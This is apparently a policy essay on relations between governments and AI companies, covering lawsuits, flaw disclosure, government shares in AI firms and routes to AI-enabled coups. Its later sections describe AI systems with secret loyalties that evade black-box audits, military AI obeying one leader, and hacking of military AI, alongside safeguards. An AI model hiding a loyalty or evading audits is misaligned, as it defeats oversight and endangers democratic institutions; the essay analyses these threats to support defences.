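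On 12 November Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the dangers of AI. Other plaintiffs have brought antitrust suits that accuse AI companies of coordinating the pace of development. A judge may well hesitate to halt a whole industry under a consumer law, but the nonprofits don't need anyone's permission to sue, and if their case survives early motions, they can force the companies to produce documents. Congress ended *Hepting* by giving AT&T immunity. A federal law overriding state AI rules might also end the San Francisco suit, depending on how broadly Congress wrote it.

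All this makes capture by the AI industry a poor description of the government as a whole, since Washington also shut one AI company out of its own best product after a complaint from a competitor and investor. Capture better describes the terms of particular documents, especially the June order and the accord, where a few companies had access that others lacked. The coalition model describes the government as a whole better, provided that it allows for more than two members and expects some of them to use the government against each other.

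### Who would notice a danger that both sides kept quiet

Suppose a company finds a serious flaw in a model that the government tested and did not object to. Disclosing the flaw would cost the company $300 million in lost sales. Staying quiet would cost it $1 billion if an outsider exposed the flaw, and nothing otherwise. A company that cares only about money discloses if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 30%. The officials also have a reason to stay quiet, because the flaw would show that their testers missed something. Early testing therefore makes a bad release less likely but gives the government a stake in the reputation of the models it has tested, so disclosure depends heavily on how likely an outsider is to find the flaw.

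Rival companies have more skill and a stronger motive to find flaws than any other outsiders, and Amazon found the jailbreak in Fable 5 within days. Amazon told Anthropic and officials, but the public learned of it only because the models became unavailable. Rivals are also starting to cooperate. Anthropic is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and the accord's signatories will meet regularly to set standards. A common scale would have helped in June, when there was no agreement on how serious Amazon's finding was. It would also let the companies decide among themselves which flaws they need not disclose to the public.

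Britain's AI Security Institute tested Fable's safeguards before the launch. It has far more money than its American counterpart but depends on the companies for access. Independent researchers can examine only what a company releases to them. The external auditors under the accord will see more, but their reports go to the company's board. The Associated Press notes that the companies can also limit outside evaluators' access or drop them.

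None of these groups can easily see a model that a company uses only internally, as OpenAI was doing before the Hugging Face intrusion, but the company's employees can. According to the Associated Press, Trump made a series of policy changes after a little-known Anthropic engineer resigned and warned about the dangers of AI. Snowden and Klein similarly had inside knowledge of the NSA's programme, as Microsoft's staff did of the company's work for Israel. An employee who speaks out usually has to give up their job and, at these companies, often a great deal of stock.

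The victims of an accident may notice it too, if the intruder leaves traces. State laws create a legal duty to report critical incidents, which the accord does not, and this is one reason the fight over overriding state laws matters for safety. At the meeting on 3 December, officials and companies jointly repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". They may be right, but cryptographers who were not at the meeting can check only if the companies publish what they found.

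## Government shares in AI companies

The US government had no financial stake in OpenAI when officials tested GPT-5.6 before its launch. OpenAI's Sam Altman had been offering the government shares in the company since 2025.

A government that owns shares in an AI company gains when the company becomes more valuable, so it has a reason to want much of what the other shareholders want, even without an order or bargain. By contrast, a government that only buys from the company wants a low price, and one that only regulates it has no direct interest in its profits. Shares that carry votes also give a government a say in what the company does. A government can have either the financial interest or the say without the other, and plans for public ownership of AI differ mainly in which of these they would give it.

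### Washington's first shares

In August 2025 President Trump called on Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, to resign over past ties to China. Days later Trump announced that the government would take about 10% of Intel, an idea he said he had suggested to Tan, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The government committed $8.9 billion for the stake, but Intel already expected most of that money. IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) explains that $5.7 billion was grants that Washington had awarded to Intel under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support American chipmaking, but had not yet paid.

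The stake made the government Intel's largest shareholder but gave it no board seats, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The news site SAN reports that the government can buy another 5% if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories. The shares give Washington little formal say in Intel, but Trump already had enough influence over the company to get them. In November 2026 Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after removing him, allegedly under intense lobbying from the White House, according to Mint's *Maybe I should do it* (2026). The government owned no Nvidia shares at the time. Its influence over chipmakers probably comes more from export licences, tariffs and subsidies than from ownership.

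The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes government shareholding, counted 41 companies in which the government held stakes by late 2026. At least one company has turned down the government's terms. Cato's *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick's Federal Takeover Attempt* describes how Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department sought 51% of a startup called Pure Lithium and held to that figure when the company offered 9.9%. Cato also points out that the CHIPS Act, which officials often cite as their authority, does not expressly allow the government to take stock.

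The government has also taken a cut of sales. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China in return for export licences. That December Trump announced that the government would take 25% of sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200, and a licensing rule in January 2026 required a share of the proceeds from covered chips, according to Mint. Lawyers questioned the first deal from the start because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

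Export controls are meant to keep dangerous technology away from rivals, but a revenue share pays the government for approving sales to them. At 25%, every $10 billion of approved sales would bring in $2.5 billion. The government's financial interest is narrower than a shareholder's, because it earns nothing extra from Nvidia's domestic sales. The arrangement has also probably been worth less than Trump hoped, since Beijing has discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips.

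### The talks about OpenAI

Altman first proposed a government stake to Trump in 2025, according to Reuters' *US officials eye government stakes in AI companies, NOTUS reports* (2026). In April 2026 OpenAI published a plan for a *public wealth fund*, an investment fund that would give every citizen, including those who own no stocks, a share of the growth from AI. On 2 June Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, announced a bill to put half of every large AI company into public ownership. Altman had been pitching his plan in private for months, Fortune (2026) reported, although the two plans looked like responses to each other.

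Trump liked the general idea. On 5 June he told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public" and that he and Sanders were not far apart on economics (Deutscher 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, his former AI adviser, opposed Sanders's bill but conceded that it appealed even to conservatives. Sacks blamed AI executives who had advertised the technology's risks without explaining its benefits.

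In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government a 5% stake, worth $42.6 billion at the company's $852 billion valuation. Altman wanted every large American developer to give the same share to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. SAN described the talks as early and conceptual, and noted that such a fund would probably need an act of Congress. Hill and Menke estimate in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* that 5% stakes in Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI would together be worth about $800 billion.

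Officials disagreed about what to do with any shares. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, favoured putting them into Trump Accounts, the savings accounts for children that Congress created in 2025, while Lutnick preferred a national fund. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* reported that it was extremely hard to persuade most of the industry beyond OpenAI to accept the idea.

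Reuters relayed in June that Anthropic was not discussing equity with the administration, and The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* repeated this in July, citing an unnamed source. Anthropic had little reason to want the government as a shareholder that summer, because the Pentagon was fighting it in court and Lutnick had the power to take its models offline again. The company does not seem to object to public claims on AI wealth in general. The findings in Sanders's Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, cite Anthropic's past proposal for a sovereign wealth fund, and Dario Amodei has suggested paying for income support with taxes on AI companies or capital gains.

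In October Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund inside the company, if its stockholders approved. Boston 25 News' *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* reports that Anthropic had not yet said who would benefit, and that the fund's legal form requires less disclosure than a foundation. The percentage matches Altman's, but the money would stay under Anthropic's control. The fund would therefore give the government no financial reason to favour the company and the public no right to the money.

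By early December 2026 neither OpenAI nor the administration had announced an agreement. In November OpenAI raised about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Nairametrics, *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation*, 2026), so the same 5% would now be worth $62.5 billion. The Senate sent Sanders's bill to its Finance Committee on the day he introduced it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, and he would have to reintroduce it in the next one. If OpenAI gives the government shares under a president it trusts, his successor will inherit them. Democrats, who won control of the next Congress, are expected to investigate the government's existing stakes. But *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (Mueller, 2026) reports that progressives are also considering how to use such stakes for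 their own goals.

### What a safety rule would cost the fund

If a new safety rule cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, from $852 billion to $766.8 billion, the government's loss would depend on how much of the company it owned.

| Public share | Value before the rule | Loss from the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $42.6 billion | $4.26 billion |
| 50% | $426 billion | $42.6 billion |
| 100% | $852 billion | $85.2 billion |

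Now suppose the rule would prevent $20 billion of harm to the public. Officials who ignore OpenAI's profits will adopt it. Officials who count the fund's loss will adopt it if the public owns 5% of the company but reject it if the public owns 50%. Their decision changes once the public owns a little over 23%.

If the $85.2 billion of value disappears, the officials should have counted all of it, whoever owns the shares, and a rule that costs that much to prevent $20 billion of harm is a bad one. If instead OpenAI's customers move to a rival that already meets the rule, the rival gains most of what OpenAI loses. The country is then hardly poorer, but a fund that owns only OpenAI still loses billions.

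Altman's wider fund would reduce this distortion. If the government owned 5% of every large developer, it would care less about which one won customers. It would still have a reason to protect the large developers as a group from startups outside the fund, foreign models, and rules that lower profits across the industry.

Owning shares in an AI company could also make a government more careful. If an accident would destroy much of the company's value, a rule that prevents the accident protects the government's investment. This incentive doesn't extend to harms that don't reduce the share price, such as surveillance of people who cannot sue.

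The 5% stake is also small compared with the corporate income tax, which already entitles the government to 21% of taxable profits. If investors' $852 billion valuation reflects what OpenAI will earn after tax, the taxes are worth about $226 billion. The safety rule would cost the Treasury $22.6 billion of that, more than five times its loss on the shares. The estimate is high, because OpenAI can use its large past losses to reduce its tax. Even so, a government that could stand up to an industry it taxes could presumably still do so if it also owned 5%. The stake is more worrying than the tax because it is tied to one company. If the government had owned part of OpenAI when it took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market for nearly three weeks, customers switching to ChatGPT would have raised the value of its shares. Outsiders already could not tell whether officials had acted out of concern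 for safety, and the shares would have given them another reason to doubt it.

General Motors provides some evidence of how government ownership affects regulation. After the 2009 bailout the government owned about 61% of the carmaker, and it sold its last shares in December 2013. Two months later GM began to recall cars with faulty ignition switches, which its compensation fund eventually linked to 124 deaths. The federal safety regulator had considered an investigation in 2010, while the government owned GM shares, and decided against it. It had made the same decision in 2007, before the bailout, so ownership may not have made it more lenient. Ownership also didn't give officials the inside knowledge that an owner might expect, because GM had kept what it knew from the regulator.

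OpenAI's motive for offering the stake is easier to work out. Its shareholders would give up 5% of their value, but they would also expect to lose 5% if they thought the safety rule had a 50% chance of coming into force. If the gift reliably prevented the rule, it would therefore pay for itself whenever the rule was otherwise more likely than not. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, calls such a stake "political insurance" and warns that it could make a state less willing to investigate the company or break it up. There is no evidence that Altman wants anything in return, and he describes the plan as a way to share AI's gains. But the gift would be useful to OpenAI even if officials promised nothing.

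### Voting, non-voting and citizen-held shares

Sanders wants the public to have power over the AI companies. He has said that Altman's plan does not go far enough because it would not give people "the ability to stand up and say no" (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). His bill would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI services, AI data centres, AI chips or advanced robotics. Each would have to issue new shares until the Treasury held half. A company with 100 shares would create 100 more and give them to the Treasury, so a shareholder's 10% stake would fall to 5% (American Action Forum, *An End to AI Competition*). Companies like Google would first have to split off their AI business.

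The shares would come in the same classes as the existing ones, so the fund would also get special shares with extra votes, like those founders often hold. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60% of the votes at Meta, and the bill would cut that to about 30% in the separated AI company if its shares followed the same pattern. With exactly half the votes, the fund could block anything that needed a majority but could not pass anything alone.

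Seven commissioners would cast the fund's votes and choose people to sit on the companies' boards. The president would nominate the commissioners from congressional leaders' lists, and at most four could come from one party. The directors they chose could put worker welfare and public safety ahead of profit without being sued by other shareholders. This partly answers the worry about the safety rule, because officials with votes could support the rule from inside the company and would have a legal duty to consider safety.

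American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, objects that representatives with the same goals would sit on the boards of companies that are supposed to compete. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate them, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce the ban. The commission's independence may also be fragile. The bill would let a president dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, but in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down similar protection for the head of the federal consumer finance agency. A president who could replace all seven commissioners would gain a vote in every leading AI company.

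*Non-voting shares* avoid that danger. Kalash would put them in a separate fund, away from the ministries that regulate or buy AI, and would rule out immunity from lawsuits and antitrust cases. But without votes, the government would lose only its formal means of control. It would still profit from the company's success and could still use licences and contracts as leverage, while the public would gain money but no influence over safety.

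A government can also have control over a company with little or no ownership. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the U.S. government took a *golden share*, which lets it veto decisions such as plant closures but gives it no real part of the company's value. Chinese officials get board seats through 1% stakes that work in much the same way. A golden share in an AI company could let officials block a dangerous release without giving them a reason to want higher profits. It could also let them block a release for political reasons, at the shareholders' expense.

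With *citizen-held shares*, as in Bessent's plan, individuals would own the shares, so a future government would find it harder to take them back or use them as leverage over a company. But people could sell them unless the law prevented it. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the early 1990s, and many sold them cheaply to insiders who ended up controlling the companies. Citizens who kept their AI shares would have the same interest in a high share price as the fund, and voters might blame a safety rule if it lowered the value of their child's account.

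Most of these plans would pay small dividends. If a fund paid out 5% of its value each year, each American would get about $6 from the OpenAI stake alone, about $117 from Altman's six-company fund, and a little over $1,000 from the $7 trillion fund that Sanders expects. Sanders's bill bars the fund from selling shares, so its payments would depend on cash that the companies don't yet pay out. He acknowledged to reporters that many AI companies are unprofitable.

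### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that advanced AI could give the governments of rich democracies less reason to invest in their citizens or listen to them, as oil has done in some poor countries. Most governments need their citizens to work. Taxes on wages and personal income supply about five-sixths of US federal revenue, so a government that neglects schools, roads or public health eventually has less to spend. Workers can also strike. A government funded by oil can pay its army and officials without relying on most of its people. If AI did most of the work, revenue would come from AI companies instead of wages, and citizens could lose the bargaining power that work gives them.

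The analogy is weaker if the resource curse is weak. Michael Ross compared 113 countries in 2001 and found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found in 2011 that growing dependence on oil did not generally make them less democratic. Many oil states may have had weak institutions before they found oil. This is encouraging for the United States, though oil never made a whole population's labour unnecessary.

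If AI replaced most workers, citizens would lose bargaining power whether or not the government owned shares in AI companies. Shares would pay the state even if its citizens didn't work, but a government without shares would depend on taxes from the same companies. Both are ways of collecting money from AI, and a government that collected none would leave the wealth with companies that could use it to influence elections. The sums from shares are also modest at present. Even Sanders's fund would yield about $350 billion a year if it paid out 5%, or roughly 7% of federal revenue, while Kuwait has often drawn around nine-tenths of its revenue from oil.

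Norway is the standard example of a country that escaped the resource curse. It was an established democracy when oil companies found large reserves off its coast in 1969. It put its oil income into a fund now worth about $2.2 trillion, and Hill and Menke point out that the fund contributes more to the budget than oil earnings do. They criticise Altman's plan because it would gradually spend the initial gift, whereas Norway's fund renews itself. But Norway's fund invests only abroad, so it never owns the Norwegian companies that Norwegian officials regulate. An American fund full of American AI companies would own companies that American officials regulate. Norway separately owns 67% of the oil company Equinor, which shows that a democracy can be the majority owner of its largest resource company. That stake may also help explain why Norway has been slow to limit drilling.

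Alaska better shows how citizens might defend a claim on AI wealth. Its fund has paid residents a dividend since 1982, and when Governor Bill Walker cut the payment roughly in half in 2016, the dividend became a central issue in state politics. The money kept the public interested in the fund, but the payment still fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, according to Sanders's bill. Alaska also abolished its income tax in 1980, after oil money began to arrive, which removed one of the financial links between the state and its workers that Drago and Laine worry about losing. Alaskans kept their votes, and politicians still compete for those votes with promises about the dividend.

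Dividends give citizens less power over a government than jobs do. Workers who strike can stop something the government needs, but people who only receive payments can withhold only their votes. This is a reason to prefer shares that citizens own outright to a fund whose payments Congress must approve each year, as Sanders's bill would require. Drago and Laine put more weight on spreading AI tools widely and strengthening democratic institutions than on redistributing profits, partly because payments give citizens so little leverage.

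Another argument for public ownership is that it would give the government influence over safety. The Fable 5 episode weakens this argument, because the government took the model off the market in a day without owning any shares, so it does not need them to stop a release. But directors on a company's board could learn about dangerous models, and incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion, before release, which the government cannot do through export letters. The bill would also require the commission to publish its votes every quarter, while there is no comparable record of why officials acted against Fable 5.

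### Full nationalisation

If the government owned the whole company, it would bear the entire $85.2 billion loss from the safety rule, but it could order the company to accept the rule anyway. In the earlier example of the ministry and the chatbot, the company wanted more than $15 million for the list of protesters once journalists began to ask questions. If the state owned the company, the fee would only move money between two state accounts, as the one-actor model assumes. The ministry could also replace a founder who refused to sell the list at any price.

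During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, Altman said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Futurism. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He added that nationalisation did not seem very likely on the current trajectory. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned that the industry would provoke nationalisation if it took white-collar jobs and refused to help the military. Karp has an interest in other companies taking this warning seriously, because Palantir sells software to the military.

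Kalash thinks nationalisation starts with equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and dependence on government contracts, and so has already begun. By that definition, the government nationalised most arms makers long ago, although they still compete, lobby and sue. But the definition does allow for how gradual the process could be. A government could add a stake, then a veto, then board seats, without any single step looking like a takeover.

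Even full ownership of an AI company would not make the government a single actor. The NSA began using Anthropic's Mythos model while its parent department was calling the company a security risk, and agencies that shared a state-owned laboratory would probably fight over it too. Engineers could still resign, although the government would keep the chips and models. Nationalising several companies would not necessarily merge them into one project either, since officials could keep them as rivals.

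Government ownership would change the legal options of people harmed by an AI company. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court held that Amtrak, the passenger railway, was part of the government for free speech purposes, because Congress had created it to serve public goals and the government had a permanent right to appoint most of its directors. On that reasoning, users of a nationalised AI company could probably claim constitutional rights against it that they do not have against OpenAI today, including protection from unreasonable searches of their conversations. But they would find it harder to win damages, because federal law bars many claims against the government that people can bring against private companies.

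## Using AI to seize power: when two consents are needed and when one is enough

A government that nationalised an AI company would still depend on engineers, who could resign, and on soldiers, who could refuse an illegal order. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research group Forethought, that sufficiently advanced AI would end that dependence. A president, a general or a company's chief executive could then take over even an established democracy with few or no accomplices. This is an *AI-enabled coup*, an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group relying on advanced AI.

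"AI-Enabled Coups" (April 2025) considers AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking, and that can run robots well enough to replace soldiers. No such AI existed when the paper was published. It examines whose help a leader would still need to seize power with such AI, and makes no claim about how many leaders would want to. Some of the routes it describes require a government and an AI company to work together, while others require only one of them, so treating the two as one actor should work well for some routes and badly for others.

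### Loyal AI, secretly loyal AI and exclusive access

*Singular loyalty* means that AI systems openly obey one person or a small group. A president could insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow presidential orders, and in a crisis the armed forces might deploy them before anyone had decided what a robot should do when an order is illegal. A chief executive could replace engineers with AI that carries out any lawful instruction, including ones that would have alarmed an engineer.

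An AI with a *secret loyalty* appears to serve the army or ministry that bought it but works for someone else, most likely a leader of the company that built it. Davidson and colleagues expect the danger to grow as AI takes over AI development, because fewer people will be watching how each new model is made. They acknowledge that in 2025 such deception was crude and easy to discover.

*Exclusive access* means that a few people can use much stronger AI than anyone else. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between a million and ten billion AI workers as capable as people. They divide the company's expected computing power, about 10²³ operations a second, by estimates of the human brain's, which range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. The result is so uncertain that it shows little more than that the number would be very large. Short leads could matter too. Davidson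 sees a 40% chance that in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as three recent years did, which would leave a rival four months behind with much weaker AI.

They expect the number of leading developers to shrink, because training costs keep rising and governments may merge projects for security. That had not happened by late 2026, when several American and Chinese companies were still competing.

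### The people who can refuse now

Coups by force often involve little fighting. In Daniel Filan's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson relies on an explanation by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Soldiers want to avoid killing one another and to end up on the winning side, so plotters try to convince them that the outcome is already settled. They capture a radio station, announce that the army is with them, and hope that nobody contradicts them. Davidson and colleagues cite a 1967 coup in Dahomey (now Benin) that took 60 troops and a 1981 coup in Ghana that took ten.

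Such plots rarely start in mature democracies, because soldiers expect one another to stay loyal to the constitution. Refusal also limits elected leaders. Davidson and colleagues give the example of Richard Nixon, who one night in October 1973 ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The third official in line carried out the order, so by the replacement test the refusals failed. But the public learned of the resignations at once, and the outcry helped start the impeachment proceedings that ended Nixon's presidency.

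An AI system given the same order would not resign or talk to reporters unless its developers had designed it to do something similar. AI soldiers would not worry about firing on their neighbours. A leader who replaces people with obedient AI no longer has subordinates who might refuse or tell the public. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a similar change in surveillance, where AI sharply reduces the cost and labour of watching people on a large scale. After a coup, the new ruler could use AI to replace strikers and eventually the supporters who had helped.

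The replacement would not have to be complete. Davidson told AXRP that a plotter might need only 10% of military AI systems if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Designers may well consider inaction the safe response to contradictory orders. It guards against accidents, but it would also mean that the other 90% did not stop whoever controlled the 10%.

All this assumes that armies hand over much of their fighting to machines. Davidson and colleagues expect militaries to be cautious about this but to give way under pressure from rivals. Governments can still choose otherwise, so this is one of the easier steps to prevent.

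### Whose agreement each route needs

Davidson and colleagues group the routes to a coup by method. They can also be sorted by whose agreement a plotter would need.

| Route | What it takes | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI openly obeys the head of state | Authority over the armed forces, and a supplier that builds the systems that way | Both |
| A president removes checks gradually, using AI for surveillance, propaganda and selective prosecution | Public office, and AI that will do this work | Both, unless the government has its own AI |
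| Someone hacks the military's AI systems | Hacking ability far beyond the defenders' | Either |
| Someone secretly builds up a robot force | AI that can design and make weapons, plus money and factories | Either |
| Military AI has a hidden loyalty | Control over how a company builds its models | The company |
| A company outgrows the state economically | A lasting monopoly on advanced AI | The company |

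Davidson and colleagues mention the last route only in passing, without judging how plausible it is. "Either" also slightly overstates the position of heads of state. A company has exclusive access to its own best models by default, whereas a president would have to intervene heavily in their development, as Davidson told AXRP. In the report's example of a president who hacks the military's robots, the government has already merged AI development into one project.

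Where a route to seizing power needs both consents, the company may only have to sell AI that doesn't refuse illegal orders, which is much less than agreeing to a coup. Davidson thinks a robot army that simply obeys the president would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it, since nobody wrote it with robots in mind. In 2026 Anthropic's rivals accepted lawful-use terms that Anthropic had resisted. Their models could not replace soldiers, and none of these companies was agreeing to anything like a coup. But the episode suggests that a future president might find it much easier to get the necessary contract than to find a company willing to join a coup.

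A company acting alone would have to keep its plan secret, while a president can act openly and claim lawful authority. Employees might reveal the company's plan, and outsiders with better tests might find a hidden loyalty in its AI years later. Davidson also points out that a general-purpose model would not control weapons directly. Contractors would build hundreds of specialised systems, with their own reviews, and the company may find it very hard to corrupt enough of them.

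Another obstacle, Filan argued, is that an AI able to hide its loyalty to a chief executive might also be hiding aims of its own, so a cautious executive would hesitate to put it in charge of an army. Davidson replied that the company could have better tests than outsiders and might trust the results. But he accepted that plotters would have to spread their AI faster than they otherwise would, so fear of losing control of it could hold them back. Reckless executives, who are the main concern, would feel less of that fear.

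Davidson is most pessimistic about countries that are already autocratic, where leaders have removed most of the checks on their power before AI arrives. It is hard to imagine a Chinese company vetoing the leadership's choice of military software, so that decision needs little more than the leadership's consent.

### What the numbers look like

The number of consents needed affects the risk of a seizure of power. Suppose, for illustration, that a head of state and the head of an AI company would each take part with probability 0.1 if given the chance. If their choices are independent, the chance that both would is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If their choices have correlation *r*, the chance that both would is 0.01 + 0.09*r*. The chance that at least one would is 0.2 minus the chance that both would (19% if their choices are independent), because adding the two probabilities double-counts the cases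 where both agree.

| Correlation (*r*) | Both would take part | At least one would |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The bottom row shows the one-actor model, in which the government and the company always make the same choice. Compared with treating them as independent, this model overstates the danger tenfold on routes that need both and understates it by nearly half on routes where one is enough. Keeping them separate therefore makes people safer when both must consent, but less safe when one is enough, because either leader could then seize power.

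In each row the two figures add up to 20%. If half of the opportunities to seize power needed both parties and half needed only one, the average would be 10% whatever the correlation. With these numbers, separation makes people safer overall only if more than half of the opportunities need both. Nobody knows the real proportion, and it could change. If a president can run a powerful model without its maker's help, or a company can build weapons without a government, one party's consent is enough for some opportunities that used to need both.

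Correlation could come from a shared crisis, shared political allies or threats. For Elon Musk's companies, it came close to 1 during the months he worked in government while running them. Rivalry lowers the correlation, since a company that sees a president seizing power may become less willing to help, though it might also decide to try to seize power first.

The assumed 10% chance that the company consents is probably too low if all it has to do is sign a contract. If it would accept the president's terms nine times out of ten, the chance that both consent rises from 1% to 9%, even if they choose independently. Competition also raises the chance. If five companies each have an independent 10% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is 41%. If the president needs only one of them, the chance that the president and at least one company consent is 4.1%, about four times the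 chance with a single company.

If any one of the five companies could seize power alone, the chance that at least one would try would be 41%. More companies reduce this danger only if they can stop one another. If a plot needed two companies, the chance that enough were willing would fall to about 8%, and if it needed three, to under 1%.

Davidson guessed that the United States had a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup, a figure he called "very made up". He reasoned that a coup needed perhaps two uncertain steps with about a 40% chance each, which gives 16%. He then wondered whether to add the company route to the presidential one. Adding is nearly right when the probabilities are small and independent. Two 10% chances, for example, combine to 19%, close to the 20% that adding gives. But the total will be much too high if the same crisis would open both routes.

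### One Western project or several

Some American officials and researchers have proposed merging the leading AI companies' work into one national project, often modeled on the Manhattan Project. Hadshar and Davidson weighed the idea in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A single project would end the race between Western companies, which tempts them to neglect safety. Pooling their chips might also extend the American lead over China, leaving more time to pause at a dangerous moment. And secrets should be easier to guard in one project than in several companies, since a thief needs only the worst-guarded copy.

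These benefits could shrink or disappear. China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the models, or blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic, and politicians who created it to beat China might refuse to slow it down. Regulation could also restrain a race among several companies without merging them. Competition sometimes improves safety, because companies look for faults in one another's systems, as Amazon did with Fable 5.

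Hadshar and Davidson think centralising is more likely to concentrate power than to bring these uncertain benefits. No competitor would have the skill to expose a hidden loyalty, and nothing would force the project to sell its best AI widely. The project would also grow closer to the government, partly because there is only one president to deal with. Designers could add boards, audits and licences for outside companies, but these would depend on policy, and a project powerful enough to ignore them might do so. They concluded, with great uncertainty, that centralising would probably do more harm than good.

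Their case against a single project depends on how well several projects would check one another. In the invented figures, a single project has one chief executive, who has a 10% chance of wanting power. Five evenly matched companies are safer only if none could seize power alone, and only slightly safer if two together could. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a few projects could collude until they resembled one. Davidson told AXRP that a carefully designed central project might even be safer than the situation in 2025, when the companies and the president faced few constraints. He preferred several regulated projects to either.

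If several countries shared an AI project, more parties could refuse consent. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. He argues it would be more legitimate, and harder to misuse, than a project run by one state or by the technology companies. Allies could restrain Washington only if they controlled something the project needed, such as some of the data centres. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a global project, which could spend more on safety because it would have no rivals. But a successful global project could become more powerful than any one of its member states.

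### Safeguards

Davidson and colleagues recommend that armies buy AI from several independent developers. Davidson told AXRP that one company's system might control a robot while another's could switch it off. A hidden loyalty in one company's models would then not be enough for a coup. The protection fails if both suppliers used the same leading model to design their systems, since both could have the same flaw. Command also needs to be divided, so that no one person can direct enough machines to stage a coup. Davidson and colleagues suggest sending orders through several officials or requiring joint approval, possibly with a judge's veto.

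Having several suppliers also strengthens the government against each of them. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that a government with only one capable AI vendor would have no leverage, and treats competition as a tool of governance. Competition helps an elected government resist a company that wants to dictate to it, but it also lets a president who wants AI without limits go to another supplier. Davidson and colleagues had hoped that contracts would protect against presidents, because governments cannot change a supplier's terms on their own. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes that protection look less likely. If the law required every supplier to include certain limits, a president could not avoid them by switching suppliers.

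Audits for secret loyalty are meant to guard against the ways a company could seize power without the government. Auditors would examine a model's internal workings, its training data and the code behind it, as well as its answers. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that tests of a model's answers alone rarely detected a hidden loyalty, while checks of the training data did better. The access auditors have therefore matters more than the number of questions they ask. Davidson and colleagues also want protections that hold against a company's most senior executives. Auditors under the White House accord may not provide this, because the companies choose them.

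Audits could also weaken companies that resist a government. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar imagined a well-meaning company that secretly built in a way to disable its AI if a government used it to seize power. Audits would remove that protection too. But a hidden off-switch is a poor safeguard, since outsiders have only the company's word about when it would be used. A publicly disclosed off-switch, with rules that a court could review, would keep much of the benefit, but armies have shown little interest in buying weapons on those terms.

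Davidson and colleagues also want models that follow the law and refuse to help anyone break it, including by tampering with other models. This would make AI systems behave more like the officials who refused Nixon. But it is hard to decide what the law requires when a president, Congress and a court disagree, or when lawyers have found a loophole. Davidson suggested on AXRP that a model could predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they were acting in good faith. Filan worried that AI might enforce the law too well, since the United States began with an illegal rebellion. Davidson agreed that automating an army means deciding in advance which side it takes in such a conflict, something human soldiers have been able to leave undecided.

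*Shared access* is meant to narrow the gap between the plotters' AI and everyone else's. If the public, legislators and opposition parties have equally good AI for planning and analysis, a president gains less from using it. For hacking tools, Davidson and colleagues would give defenders access first, roughly as Anthropic did with Mythos in 2026. For weapons design, they would limit access but involve several government bodies, including the legislature. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would add independent oversight bodies with subpoena power. They would also put expiry dates on any decision-making authority given to AI systems, so that someone has to renew it deliberately.

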